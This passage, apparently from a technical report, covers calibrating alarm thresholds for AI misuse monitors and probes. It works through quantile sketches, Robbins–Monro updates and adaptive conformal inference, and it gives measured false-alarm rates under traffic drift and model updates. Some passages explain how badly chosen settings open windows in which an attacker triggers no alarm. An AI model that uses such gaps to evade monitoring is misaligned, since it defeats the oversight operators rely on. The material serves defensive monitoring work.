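The surviving scores move to a second compactor, which also discards half of its scores when its buffer fills, and so on up a chain. Karnin and colleagues noticed that the lower compactors, whose scores have small weights, can be much smaller than the top one with little loss of accuracy. The memory is then proportional to 1/ε and does not grow with the stream, which is the best possible for additive error, up to a constant factor. *Streaming Quantiles Algorithms with Small Space and Update Time* (2019) modified KLL in four ways and found that the changes roughly doubled its accuracy in practice.

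KLL is still a poor choice for an alarm threshold because it spreads its memory evenly across the distribution. If a sketch holds 600 scores from a stream of 2 million, each represents 3,333 on average, which is more than the 2,000 exceedances the operator wants to count. An error limit of 0.01% requires at least 10,000 stored scores, nearly all in parts of the distribution where nobody would set a threshold.

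The t-digest is often much more accurate in practice than in its worst case, but Łukasiewicz, Tětek and Veselý (2025) found in *SplineSketch* that Greenwald–Khanna and KLL do only slightly better on real data than in theirs. Their own sketch, also called SplineSketch, divides the range of scores into adjustable buckets and draws a smooth curve through the counts. It was 2 to 20 times as accurate as a t-digest of the same size, and it has a proven limit on its error. That limit is again additive, however, and the researchers present relative-error sketches, which use more memory, as the better choice for tails.

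### Relative rank error: ReqSketch

For an alarm threshold, the error in the estimated number of scores above it should shrink along with that number. A relative-error sketch with ε = 5% guarantees an estimate within 5% of the true count, so the estimate is between 1,900 and 2,100 if 2,000 scores lie above a point, and between 950 and 1,050 if 1,000 do. The false-alarm rate therefore stays within 5% of the target, whether that is 0.1% or 0.05%, apart from the sampling error that an exact method would also have. With 2,000 exceedances, that sampling error is about 2%, so reducing the sketch error far below 1% gains almost nothing.

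The standard definition counts ranks from the bottom, which makes the sketch most accurate for the lowest scores. At the 99.9% quantile, nearly all the scores lie below, so a 5% relative error in rank can be up to 5% of the entire stream, fifty times the 0.1% target. The operator has to reverse the order, for example by giving the sketch each score with its sign changed. Everything below assumes this reversal.

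The relative-error guarantee determines which scores the sketch must store. Cormode, Karnin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Relative Error Streaming Quantiles* that the sketch must keep all of the highest 1/ε scores, because the allowed error in their ranks is less than one position, so the ranks must be exact. It must keep about every second one of the next 2/ε scores, about every fourth of the next 4/ε, and so on. With ε = 5%, it keeps the top 20 scores, then 20 of the next 40, then 20 of the next 80. Around the 2,000th-highest score, it needs about one score in 64.

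Their algorithm, ReqSketch, gets close to this pattern by changing the KLL compactor. The upper half of each buffer is off limits, so the highest scores in it never take part in a compaction. The program divides the other half into sections of equal size and compacts a varying number of them, starting from the lowest scores. The number of sections follows a fixed schedule:

1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, …

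The lowest section takes part in every compaction, the next in every second one, and the third in every fourth. To choose how many sections to compact, the program counts the ones at the end of a counter's binary form and adds one. Scores near the protected half are therefore rarely at risk of being discarded. Always compacting the whole lower half would be simpler, but memory would have to grow with 1/ε² to keep the same guarantee.

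With the schedule, ReqSketch stores on the order of (1/ε) · log^1.5(εn) scores. That is about 1,350 scores for ε = 5% and a day of the hypothetical deployment, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms. An additive sketch would need an error limit of 0.005% to give the same guarantee at a 0.1% target, and so would store at least 20,000 scores. After a month, or 60 million exchanges, the ReqSketch figure rises only to about 2,000, while an exact list of the highest scores would have grown to 60,001.

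Cormode, Mishra and colleagues tested an improved ReqSketch on randomly shuffled data and found that the spread of its errors was less than a tenth of what the theory allows. The sketch took 55 nanoseconds per value, compared with 129 for the t-digest. The theory assumes that the scores don't depend on the sketch's random choices, which is reasonable unless an attacker can see the sketch's answers.

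A single threshold doesn't need even this much. Cormode, Karnin and colleagues mention an older algorithm by Manku, Rajagopalan and Lindsay that achieves a relative error for one quantile chosen in advance. Its memory use doesn't grow with the stream, but it requires the stream's length beforehand.

### Newer relative-error sketches

Any method must store at least about (1/ε) · log(εn) scores, even with access to all the data at once, so ReqSketch is only a factor of √log(εn) from the optimum, or about 4 for a day of exchanges. Gribelyuk, Sawettamalya and colleagues closed most of this gap in *Near-Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantile Estimation via Elastic Compactors*. They made the compactors resizable, and the program moves memory between them as the data change. This works because a stream can be difficult for any one compactor but not for all of them at once. They left open whether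 two of their sketches can be merged.

*Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Seamless Mergeability via Adaptive Compactors* (Domes and Veselý, 2025) changes ReqSketch's compaction schedule. ReqSketch decides how much to compact by counting past compactions, regardless of the scores. An adaptive compactor instead records past compactions by marking scores. After each compaction, it marks a section of the more extreme scores that stayed in the buffer, and the marks determine how far the next compaction may reach. When two compactors merge, their marked scores stay marked. This makes the proof for merged sketches much shorter, and memory use is very close to optimal when the merged sketches summarise similar amounts of data.

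A year later the same two researchers added a better way to divide memory among the compactors. In *Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability*, Domes and Veselý (2026) prove a tighter memory bound than Gribelyuk and colleagues, for a sketch that can be merged freely. On streams of up to a billion values, their sketch did about as well as ReqSketch on a single stream and had about half the error after merging. The program is less than 300 lines of Python, and its settings have not yet been tuned. They also report a subtle flaw in the original error analysis of ReqSketch, which they say is fixable. All these sketches are small at the scale of one alarm threshold, so I expect operators to choose by software quality. ReqSketch has the advantage there because it has a production version in the Apache DataSketches library.

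### Relative value error: DDSketch and UDDSketch

DDSketch limits the error in the threshold's value. It is a histogram with buckets that widen in proportion to the values in them. For an accuracy a, bucket i counts the values between gⁱ⁻¹ and gⁱ, where

g = (1 + a)/(1 − a)

Each bucket's representative value then approximates any value in the bucket with a relative error of at most a. With a = 1%, each bucket is about 2% wider than the one before.

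The effect of a 1% relative error in the threshold depends on whether the scores are logits or probabilities. If the threshold is a logit of 6, the error is 0.06 logits. When the fraction of scores above the threshold falls by a factor of e per logit, this changes the false-alarm rate by about 6% of its value, which is acceptable. The same threshold expressed as a probability is 0.9975, and a 1% error could put it anywhere from 0.988 to above 1. A threshold of 0.988 would raise the false-alarm rate to 0.51%, and with a threshold above 1 the monitor would never raise an alarm.

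Even with logits, the accuracy depends on where zero is. Adding 50 to every score and to the threshold doesn't change which scores raise an alarm, but a 1% error on a threshold of 56 is 0.56 logits, which could put the alarm rate anywhere from 57% to 175% of the target. Łukasiewicz and colleagues point out that the rank error of such sketches can be arbitrarily large. A block of tied scores just below the true threshold is enough to cause this, as it is with P-square.

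DDSketch works on a better scale if the program gives it the odds eˢ instead of the logit s, because a 1% error in the odds is an error of 0.01 in the logit at every threshold. But buckets that widen by a constant factor in the odds have equal width in the logit, so the operator may as well use a plain histogram of the logits. With 2,000 bins of width 0.02, it covers logits from −20 to 20 in about 8 kB. It counts the scores above each bin edge exactly, so if the tail thins as before, the lowest edge that meets a 0.1% target gives a rate between 0.098% and 0.1%. Cormode, Mishra and colleagues likewise call a simple logarithmic histogram optimal for value error when the range is fixed. I know of no sketch that is clearly better for one well-behaved probe. However, the histogram's range must still fit after the next model update, and a large group of nearly equal scores can put too many scores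 in one bin.

When the range is unknown, DDSketch adds buckets as values arrive. If it reaches its maximum number of buckets, it merges the two lowest, which reduces accuracy only for the lowest quantiles. Epicoco, Melle and colleagues (2020), in *UDDSketch*, object that nobody can then say which quantiles remain accurate for an arbitrary distribution. UDDSketch merges all buckets in pairs instead. Each round of merging squares g and nearly doubles the error limit, from 1% to 2% and then to 4%, but the same limit holds for every quantile. They compared the two sketches on 15 artificial datasets of 10 million values, estimating the minimum, the maximum and every tenth percentile between, and UDDSketch was more accurate overall.

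For an alarm threshold I would still prefer the original DDSketch to UDDSketch. With 1,024 buckets and an accuracy of 1%, DDSketch covers values from 20 down to about 0.00000003 before it has to merge buckets, and it then loses detail among the smallest values. In UDDSketch, a few logits extremely close to zero can stretch the range and lower the accuracy everywhere. Both sketches accept only positive values, so negative logits need a second sketch unless the program records odds instead of logits.

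### Combining sketches from many servers

Karnin and colleagues call a sketch mergeable if combining the sketches of two streams gives an error no larger than that of a single sketch of all the data. Full mergeability extends this to any number of merges in any order, which matters when 100 servers report at different times.

KLL and ReqSketch are fully mergeable. Merging joins the buffers at each level and compacts any that are too full, and ReqSketch also combines the counters that drive its compaction schedule. Nobody has shown that the Greenwald–Khanna summary is fully mergeable, though it supports a restricted, one-way merge. Plain histograms merge exactly, by adding the counts in matching bins, and so does DDSketch if all servers use the same accuracy and none has merged buckets to save space. In the earlier example, where two servers had separate thresholds of 3.0 and 6.0, the merged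 histogram would give the common threshold of 5.46 to within a bin.

Merging t-digests works well in practice, although its accuracy isn't guaranteed. The program sorts all the centroids together and makes one pass, as it does with a full buffer. Dunning and Ertl split a million values into 5, 20 or 100 equal parts and built a digest for each. When the parts used compression 200 and the final digest used 100, the result was about as accurate as a single digest, and accuracy improved with more parts. When every digest used compression 100, the result was less accurate. Each server should therefore keep a finer digest than the operator finally needs, which takes only around 1 kB per digest.

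Merging also lets an operator keep one sketch per hour and combine only the recent ones. Subtracting old scores from a single running sketch is much harder. Domes and Veselý note that no small sketch can keep a relative-error guarantee if scores may be deleted freely, because one could recover the entire stream by repeatedly querying the sketch for the most extreme score and then deleting that score.

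The list of highest scores also merges exactly. If each of the 100 servers sends its top 2,001 scores for the day, the central program can find the overall top 2,001, because any score missing from its server's list has at least 2,001 scores above it. The servers send 800 kB in total. This method is hard to improve on when the daily volume is known and there is only one threshold.

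## Stochastic approximation: adjusting the threshold after every score

A quantile sketch can supply any quantile, but an operator with one target alarm rate needs only one. Stochastic approximation stores only the threshold and adjusts it after every score, with no sorting. The threshold goes up if the score raised an alarm and down by much less if it didn't. If the step size stays fixed over time, the threshold can follow changing traffic. Choosing the step size is hard because the usual textbook choices fail badly at the 99.9% quantile.

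### The rule and where it comes to rest

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the level of an input at which an uncertain response reaches a chosen average. One of their applications is a quantile of values that the experimenter never sees. The experimenter can only pick a level and learn whether the next value fell at or below it, as when a toxicologist picks a dose and sees whether the animal dies. After each answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, the level moves by

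step × (desired share of yes answers − answer)

For an alarm threshold t, the desired share is 1 − α. Let A be 1 if the score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the answer is 1 − A. With a step of η, the rule becomes

new t = t + η(A − α)

If S(t) is the share of scores above the threshold t, each score moves t by η(S(t) − α) on average. The threshold tends to rise when the alarm rate is above α and fall when it is below, so it settles where the alarm rate equals α. Because this rate covers all traffic, including real misuse, a surge of misuse would push the threshold up.

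Robbins and Monro proved that the threshold converges to the true quantile if the steps shrink at a suitable speed. Their proof tracks the average squared distance between the two. Each update increases this distance by a noise term proportional to the square of the step, and reduces it by an amount proportional to the step itself, because the average movement is towards the quantile. If the squared steps have a finite sum, the total noise is finite, and if the steps themselves have an infinite sum, the reductions continue until the distance goes to zero. Steps of C/n after n scores meet both conditions for any positive C. The proof doesn't establish how long convergence takes, and Robbins and Monro did not claim that the method was efficient.

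### Shrinking steps and the thin tail

The speed depends on the density f of the scores at the threshold, which is the share of scores per logit there. Near the true quantile, a threshold that is too high by e has an alarm rate of about α − fe. A step of C/n therefore multiplies the average error by 1 − Cf/n, and after n scores the effect of a bad start has shrunk in proportion to n^(−Cf). If Cf is above ½, the random part of the error has a standard deviation of about

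√(α(1 − α)/n) / f × Cf / √(2Cf − 1)

The first factor is the error of the sample quantile, which an operator gets by sorting all the scores. The second factor is smallest at C = 1/f, where it equals 1, so a method that stores one number can in principle match the accuracy of sorting.

Suppose that the tail thins by a factor of e per logit, as before. At a 0.1% target, the density at the threshold is then 0.001 per logit. The best C is 1,000, and C has to exceed 500 to get the normal rate of improvement. C = 1 looks harmless and is useless. Over the 2 million exchanges of a day in the hypothetical deployment, it can lower the threshold by at most

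0.001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/2,000,000) ≈ 0.015 logits

An operator who starts 3 logits too high would still be nearly 3 logits too high at the end of the year.

C = 1,000 has the opposite problem. If the first score raises an alarm, the threshold jumps by 999 logits and can then fall by at most 1/n logits at the n-th score. *The Proximal Robbins-Monro Method* (2015) gives the example of estimating the 99.9% quantile of a standard normal distribution, which is 3.09. With the textbook constant of 297 and a starting value of −10, the first step almost certainly lands at 287, and the return to 3.09 takes at least e^956 values. In simulations with 100,000 values, only constants between roughly 11 and 15 worked, because a constant of 13.1 happens to move the estimate from −10 to about 3 in the first step. With a constant of 0.1, the estimate had reached only −8.8 on average by the end.

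The remedy in that paper is to evaluate the alarm rate at the end of each step instead of at its beginning. The new threshold x solves

x = t + γ(S(x) − α)

where γ is the step. Since S(x) − α changes sign at the true quantile, x cannot overshoot it. From −10 with γ = 297, the first step leads to 1.74, and the estimate is within 0.01 of the truth by the hundredth. The program doesn't know S, so it approximates each solution with 50 small steps on fresh values. This version gave sensible estimates at every constant tested, though at 0.1 the average was 2.84, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.23%.

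The remedy for P-square's slow start also works here for a monitor. The operator takes the starting value from the first 20,000 scores and begins the updates at n = 20,000, where the step is only 1,000/20,000 = 0.05 logits. *Large scale in transit computation of quantiles for ensemble runs* (2019), a paper on simulation output, instead uses steps of the form C/n^γ and varies the exponent γ along the stream, so that the estimate moves freely at first and settles later.

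### Estimating the density along the way

The best C depends on a density the operator doesn't know. *A Space-Efficient Recursive Procedure for Estimating a Quantile of an Unknown Distribution* (Tierney, 1983) estimates this density from the same stream by counting how many values land close to the current quantile estimate. Tierney proved that the resulting quantile estimate behaves like the sample quantile in large samples. The density estimate can also be used to estimate the error.

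Estimating the density takes many exchanges in the tail. In the running example, only one score in 5,000 falls within 0.1 logits of the threshold, and estimating the density to within about 10% takes 100 such scores, or 500,000 exchanges. If the tail is exponential, an operator can estimate the density with less data by dividing the alarm rate by the alarming scores' average excess over the threshold. This uses every alarm, and 100 alarms arrive within about 100,000 exchanges. Avoiding a C that is too small matters more than precision. By the formula above, doubling the best C makes the error only 15% larger, but if C is halved, the error no longer shrinks at the normal rate. *Efficient Construction of Test-Inversion Confidence Intervals Using Quantile Regression* (2016) uses twice the optimal constant for this reason, and warns that the plain procedure works poorly for extreme quantiles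 even though it is fully efficient in theory.

Liechty, Lin and McDermott (2003), in *Single-pass low-storage arbitrary quantile estimation for massive datasets*, tested Tierney's method in 100 runs of 10 million values each. For medians it was as accurate as sorting. For the 0.1% quantile of a normal distribution, which is exactly as hard to estimate as the 99.9% quantile, its mean squared error was about 8,400 times that of the sample quantile. The average estimate was nearly right, but a typical run missed by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to shift an intended 0.1% false-alarm rate to between about 0.04% and 0.24%. Liechty and colleagues attribute the error to the small initial sample, which seldom contains anything near an extreme quantile.

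The paper's own method keeps 100 values with estimated ranks. It interpolates a rank for each new value, then discards the value that is least informative about the target rank. In the same test, its squared error was 0.99 times that of the sample quantile. Nobody has proved a limit on its error, but this result makes it a strong choice for steady traffic, and storing 100 numbers takes little memory.

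Chen, Lambert and Pinheiro (2000) wanted to track quantiles, such as the 99% quantile of call length, for each of millions of telephone customers, whose habits change. In *Incremental Quantile Estimation for Massive Tracking*, they give recent data a constant weight w in both the threshold and the density estimate, so the step becomes w/f. In their simulations, this exponentially weighted version beat other low-memory estimates, especially for extreme quantiles that changed over time. With w = 1/100,000 and the density above, the step is 0.01 logits. The program also needs an upper limit on the step, because the estimated density falls towards zero when no score has landed near the threshold for a while, which makes the step very large.

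*Quantile Tracking in Dynamically Varying Data Streams* (2019) describes another variant, which moves the threshold in proportion to its distance from the new score. This speeds up recovery from a large error, but it also lets a single extreme score move the threshold much more than an ordinary alarm does.

### Frugal streaming

*Frugal Streaming for Estimating Quantiles* (Ma, Muthukrishnan and Sandler, 2014) reduces the memory to one number per stream, which is all the update needs to store. Each move changes the estimate by one unit (*Space-Efficient Private Estimation of Quantiles*, 2025), and the probabilities of moving up and down depend on the target quantile. For the 99.9% quantile, a score above the estimate moves it up with probability 0.999, and a score below moves it down with probability 0.001.

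The average movement is the same as under the Robbins–Monro rule with a step of one unit, but the random downward moves add as much variance as the alarms do, so the threshold fluctuates about 1.4 times as much. Storing a second number lets the step size adapt, and Ma and colleagues found that this version converged much faster on web traffic and Twitter data. An operator with 2,000 thresholds saves only a few kilobytes of memory with these methods. The saving would matter to a company that wanted a separate threshold for each of 100 million users, but most of those users would never produce enough exceedances to set one.

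### Constant steps

Shrinking steps eventually make the threshold respond as slowly as the old P-square markers. An operator who expects the traffic to change can keep η constant. Each score then multiplies small errors by 1 − ηf, so the influence of past scores fades over roughly 1/(ηf) scores. With η = 0.01 logits and f = 0.001, that is 100,000 scores, or 72 minutes of the hypothetical traffic.

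The price is that the threshold never settles. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Central Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent Quantile Estimators*, proved that, for small steps and independent scores, its position varies around the true quantile in a normal distribution with variance

ηα(1 − α)/(2f)

In the running example the standard deviation is 0.07 logits, which makes the alarm rate vary by about 7% of its value. Sorting the latest 200,000 scores would give the same precision. For an exponential tail the density is proportional to α, so α almost cancels out of the standard deviation. A stricter target therefore doesn't increase the jitter at a given η, but it lengthens the memory, to a million scores at a target of 0.01%.

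| Step η (logits) | Memory in scores | Memory in time | Jitter of the threshold | Jitter of the alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 7 minutes | 0.22 logits | about 22% |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 72 minutes | 0.07 logits | about 7% |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 12 hours | 0.02 logits | about 2% |

These are calculated values for a 0.1% target. Wei and colleagues checked their formula at the 75% quantile of two distributions. In most of their tests, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 92% to 96% of the time. At the smallest step, coverage for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution was only 86% after 50,000 values. That many values is about four memory lengths, and the starting value was probably still affecting the estimate.

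An operator can shrink the step at first and then hold it constant. For example, a step of 1,000/n falls to 0.01 at n = 100,000 and can stay there. Averaging the moving threshold over a whole day also removes most of the jitter. This average is about as precise as the quantile of the day's sorted scores, but it reacts to changes just as slowly as that quantile does.

With η = 0.01, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.00999 logits, while a quiet score lowers it by only 0.00001. A threshold that is too low climbs fast because alarms are frequent, but one that is too high can fall by no more than 0.00001 per score, however wrong it is. For the exponential tail, a threshold that starts 3 logits too low comes within 0.1 logits of the right value after about 230,000 scores, or under three hours. One that starts 3 logits too high takes about 520,000 scores, or more than six hours, and for much of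 that time the monitor misses attacks it should catch. It is therefore safer to start too low, if the reviewers can handle the extra alarms.

Related scores are a problem here, as they are in a calibration set. If one penetration tester's session produces 21 alarms in a row, the threshold rises by 0.21 logits for all users, and the alarm rate on other traffic drops by 19%.

The rule works better than P-square across many servers. Robbins and Monro described a version that collects several answers at one level before moving it. If all servers use the same threshold and report a total of N exchanges and K alarms, the central program adds η(K − αN) to the threshold and sends the new value back. The servers send two counts a minute and no scores, which would also satisfy a company that has promised not to keep scores. The batch must be much smaller than the rule's memory of 100,000 scores, or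 the corrections overshoot.

### A bound that holds for any scores

Everything so far assumed independent scores from a fixed distribution. One property of the constant-step rule needs no assumption at all, and its proof takes two lines. Add up the updates over T scores:

t_end − t_start = η × (number of alarms − αT)

Dividing by ηT gives

average alarm rate − α = (t_end − t_start) / (ηT)

After T scores, the average alarm rate differs from the target by the threshold's net movement divided by ηT, where η is the step size. If all scores lie in a range of width B, the threshold falls whenever it is above the range, because no score raises an alarm, and rises whenever it is below, because every score does. A threshold that starts in the range can therefore leave it by at most one step, so the average alarm rate differs from the target by at most (B + η)/(ηT).

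For logits between −10 and 10 and a step of 0.01, the surplus or deficit of alarms can never exceed 2,001. In the worst case, T has to be about 20 million scores, or ten days of traffic, for the average alarm rate to be within 10% of a 0.1% target. If the threshold ends up only 1 logit from where it began, a million scores are enough.

A larger step makes the bound tighter and the threshold noisier. That should arouse some suspicion of the bound as a measure of quality.

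### Adaptive conformal inference

The bound became well known through conformal prediction, whose ordinary guarantee fails when the data drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, wanted prediction intervals that contain the true outcome 90% of the time even in a changing market. They adjust the requested error level instead of the threshold. After each outcome,

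new level = level + γ(α − error)

where the error is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The program then reads the threshold for that level from past scores. Summing the updates gives the same kind of bound. On stock volatility and on county results from the 2020 US election, the coverage over recent data stayed about as close to 90% as coin flips with the right odds would have, while a fixed level strayed much further.

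Their error bound is lowest when the step is proportional to the square root of the typical change per observation, because a smaller step makes the threshold lag further behind the drift and a larger one adds jitter. In the running example with η = 0.01, if benign scores rise steadily by 1 logit a day, the threshold lags by 0.05 logits, slightly less than the jitter.

The settings Gibbs and Candès used, γ = 0.005 with an error target of 10%, don't carry over to alarm thresholds. With the same γ and a target of 0.1%, one alarm would take the level from 0.001 to about −0.004. A negative level means an infinite threshold, and it would take 799 quiet exchanges for the level to climb back to zero. Nothing could raise an alarm during that time, which is about 35 seconds in the large deployment or 19 hours in a stream of 1,000 exchanges a day. Someone who had just triggered an alarm could therefore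 continue without triggering another, even though the long-run bound would still hold. A γ of 0.00001 avoids this and corresponds to a step of 0.01 logits, but it would then take almost a billion scores for the general bound for the level to come within a tenth of the target. For a monitor, it is simpler to adjust the logit threshold directly.

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adjusts the threshold after every score and treats the constant-step rule as the proportional part of a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard feedback device in engineering. The integral part adds a correction based on the total surplus of errors, and the derivative part adds a forecast of the next scores. An operator could use the forecast when scores follow a predictable daily cycle.

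The integral part is more doubtful. As *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) states it, the correction is

K tan(I log n / (n c))

where I is the surplus of errors after n observations, K a gain and c a constant that sets how soon the correction becomes steep. With K = 1 logit and c = 1, a day with twice the intended number of alarms raises the threshold by only 0.015 logits, so the constants need rescaling for rare alarms. Once it works, it has an awkward effect. After a morning with too many false alarms, it holds the threshold too high in the afternoon until the total is right again. That is useful if reviewers have a fixed daily budget. It does nothing for detection, since an attack in the afternoon is no less dangerous because the morning was noisy.

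Several later methods try to avoid committing to one setting:

- *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adapts the step size to the drift and bounds the error over short stretches as well as in the long run.
- *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* runs several PID controllers with different settings and combines them as the data come in.
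- *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) uses the size of each error in the update as well as its occurrence.
- *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recalculates all the old scores whenever the prediction model changes.

Recalculating old scores has little benefit when the probe's weights stay fixed, and the computation per observation grows with the square of the number of observations stored. These methods were designed for forecasting, where error targets are closer to 10% than 0.1% and observations number in the thousands.

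### Decaying steps and the cost of a tight bound

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, wanted both the long-run bound and a threshold that settles. They proved that, with constant steps and independent data, coverage at a single moment hits 0 and 1 infinitely often. A monitor's threshold would therefore be above every score at some times and below every score at others. With steps of 0.01 logits, the threshold would climb above all scores only after hundreds of alarms in close succession, and the expected wait for that is extremely long. But with the 0.005 setting of Gibbs and Candès, something similar would happen after almost every alarm.

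Steps proportional to n^(−0.6), or to n^(−1/2−ε) for any small ε > 0, make the threshold converge to the true quantile when the scores are independent. For arbitrary scores, the average alarm rate differs from the target by at most (B + η₁)/(η_T T), where B is the range of the scores and η₁ and η_T are the first and last steps. Having both guarantees for one algorithm was new. But for an extreme target such as 0.1%, with a first step of 1 logit and a 20-logit range, it takes about 20 trillion scores for the bound to fall to 0.01 percentage points, or some 28,000 years of the hypothetical traffic. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow the operator to enlarge the step again when the data seem to have shifted, and the bound still holds if this happens rarely enough.

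Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, showed that some of this tension is unavoidable. On independent traffic, even a perfect threshold produces a total number of alarms that varies by about √(αT) after T scores (the ±45 a day calculated earlier). A rule that keeps the total closer to the target than that must sometimes move the threshold away from the correct value.

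They consider rules that keep the average error rate within κ/T^β of the target after every T, for a constant κ, and count the decisions on which such a rule differs from a perfect threshold. For β up to ½, the lowest achievable count grows like √T, no faster than with ordinary calibration on past data. For larger β, it grows like T^β. The constant-step rule has β = 1, so its wrong decisions grow in proportion to the traffic. In the running example, the jitter puts about 110 exchanges a day on the wrong side of the ideal threshold. A threshold from the previous day's sorted scores would misplace about 36 if the traffic were steady.

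Gui and colleagues also give a rule that reaches the best possible rate. It uses the ordinary quantile of past scores and intervenes only when the next outcome could break the bound. In their simulations, with a 10% target and 250,000 observations, it accumulated fewer wrong decisions than decaying steps did under the same guarantee. Intervening makes sense for prediction sets, but less for a monitor, because the rule would ignore the exchange's score, letting the exchange through to prevent too many alarms or raising an alarm to prevent too few. With β = ½ and κ = ½, it would almost never have to intervene on steady traffic. If the threshold were stuck too high, the first forced alarm would come after 250,000 exchanges.

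### Right on average, wrong at nine in the morning

The long-run bound applies only to the average alarm rate, regardless of which exchanges raise the alarms. A program that flagged every thousandth exchange without looking at its score would keep that average at 0.1%.

The constant-step rule does use the scores, but its alarm rate can still be wrong for hours while the average stays right. Suppose that benign scores are 1 logit higher from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., that traffic is constant all day, and that η is 0.01. At 9 a.m. the alarm rate jumps to 0.27%, and the threshold takes more than two hours to get within 0.1 logits of its new level. At 9 p.m. the rate drops to 0.04%, and the threshold takes more than three hours to come back down. By the summing argument, there are 100 extra alarms while the threshold rises by 1 logit and 100 too few while it falls, so the day's total is almost exactly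 2,000 and the average rate is 0.1%.

Tied scores can keep the rate wrong permanently. In the earlier bfloat16 example, where 0.25% of exchanges tie at the highest score, the rule moves the threshold back and forth across the tie. The rate is 0.25% about 40% of the time and zero otherwise, which again averages 0.1%.

Daily totals are therefore a poor check on this rule. On steady traffic they vary by only about 10 alarms, compared with 45 for a perfect fixed threshold, because every surplus of alarms raises the threshold and suppresses the next ones. Hourly counts are more informative. The hypothetical deployment should produce 83 alarms an hour, give or take 9 by chance, so the jump at 9 a.m. would be obvious by 10 a.m.

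## Thresholds when the traffic or the model changes

An operator can plan for the nine o'clock jump because it happens every day, but new customers, new products and new model versions don't arrive on a regular schedule. In published tests on traffic that differed from the calibration data, some false-alarm rates were above target and others were below, in one case by a factor of ten.

| Monitor | Traffic tested | Target | Measured rate |
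|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | SWE-chat coding sessions | 1% | 0.09% |
| Iris Cyber Probe | Synthetic sessions | 1% | 0.21% |
| Iris Cyber Probe | Deployment sessions | 1% | 1.32% |
| Iris Cyber Probe | CyberSecEval security requests | 1% | 2.00% |
| Iris Cyber Probe | Handshake sessions | 1% | 3.61% |
| Iris Cyber Probe | Gray Swan sessions | 5% | 19.3% |
| Gao's activation monitor | AgentDojo cases | 10% | 18.7% |
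| Anthropic's older text classifiers | All production traffic | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Anthropic's exchange classifier | All production traffic | 0.1% | 0.038% |

The breakdown by source from Alfano and colleagues shows that the Iris probe's overall rate of 0.98% at the 1% target is an average of very different rates. The percentages imply that the probe flagged 34 benign sessions: 24 from deployment data, 6 from Handshake, 3 synthetic ones and 1 from Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them. The overall rate stayed near the target because the validation data contained the same sources in nearly the same proportions. A customer whose work resembled the Handshake sessions would still have had more than three times the planned number of interruptions. The Gray Swan rate at the 5% target is much less certain, since it comes from 11 of only 57 sessions and has a standard error of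 8.6 percentage points.

The monitor raised an alarm on 14 of 75 AgentDojo cases, which is hard to explain by chance. Gao calculates that a count this high had a probability of 0.17% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, even allowing for an unlucky threshold. Cunningham and colleagues saw the opposite error, too few alarms, with both text-based systems, presumably because production traffic contained fewer provocative requests than WildChat. The alarm rates for those two systems include harmful traffic, so their false-alarm rates were, if anything, even lower.

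In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such errors. They calibrated five jailbreak detectors to a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. Four of the detectors, including a linear probe, read the model's internal state. The probe flagged between 12% and 26% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model and the collection. On WildChat, one of these collections, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target. Calibrating one detector on 200 real prompts instead gave a lower rate, so the small size of the calibration set did not explain the errors. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. The cause was that Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, perhaps partly because the probe had been trained on other Dolly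 prompts.

Calibrating on real prompts brought the rates back near 5%, but it also showed how much the low threshold had inflated the detectors' apparent performance. The share of attacks that the probe caught fell from 95% to about 70% on Llama-2, and from about 77% to 40% on Vicuna.

The absence of false alarms on a calibration set is little evidence about the false-alarm rate on new kinds of work. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a guardrail that compares texts for similarity. At its chosen threshold, the guardrail raised no alarms on 192 legitimate calibration replies from each of two models. If the replies were independent, that result would put the false-alarm rate at 1.6% at most, with 95% confidence. With new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

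### Changes in the traffic

The simplest cause of drift is a change in who uses the system. Suppose that office work has a false-alarm rate of 0.02% at the current threshold and programming has 0.22%. With 60% office work, the overall rate is

0.6 × 0.02% + 0.4 × 0.22% = 0.10%

If several software companies sign up and office work falls to 30%, the false-alarm rate rises to 0.16%. In the hypothetical deployment, false alarms increase from 2,000 to 3,200 a day, and the number of reviewers needed increases from 21 to 33. This happens even though no existing customer has changed behaviour and the scores within each segment are the same.

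A shift towards longer sessions also raises the false-alarm rate when the session is the alarm unit. The distribution of token scores may not change, so a check on token scores would miss the shift.

New uses are harder to prepare for because the calibration data contain nothing like them. Alfano and colleagues recount that in October 2026, AI models uncovered critical flaws in widely used software and cyberattacks increased. Many engineers presumably then asked for help with patches and forensics, which a cyber probe can easily mistake for an attack. Reweighting the previous month's scores could not have produced the right threshold for these requests.

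### Stale probes after a model update

Updating a model changes its activations, so a probe trained before the update may misread them. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and private personal data, and to distinguish dangerous prompts from safe ones that merely sound dangerous. Duan then changed the models in up to 12 ways without retraining the probes. With six layers and five training samples for each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

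The main measure was AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

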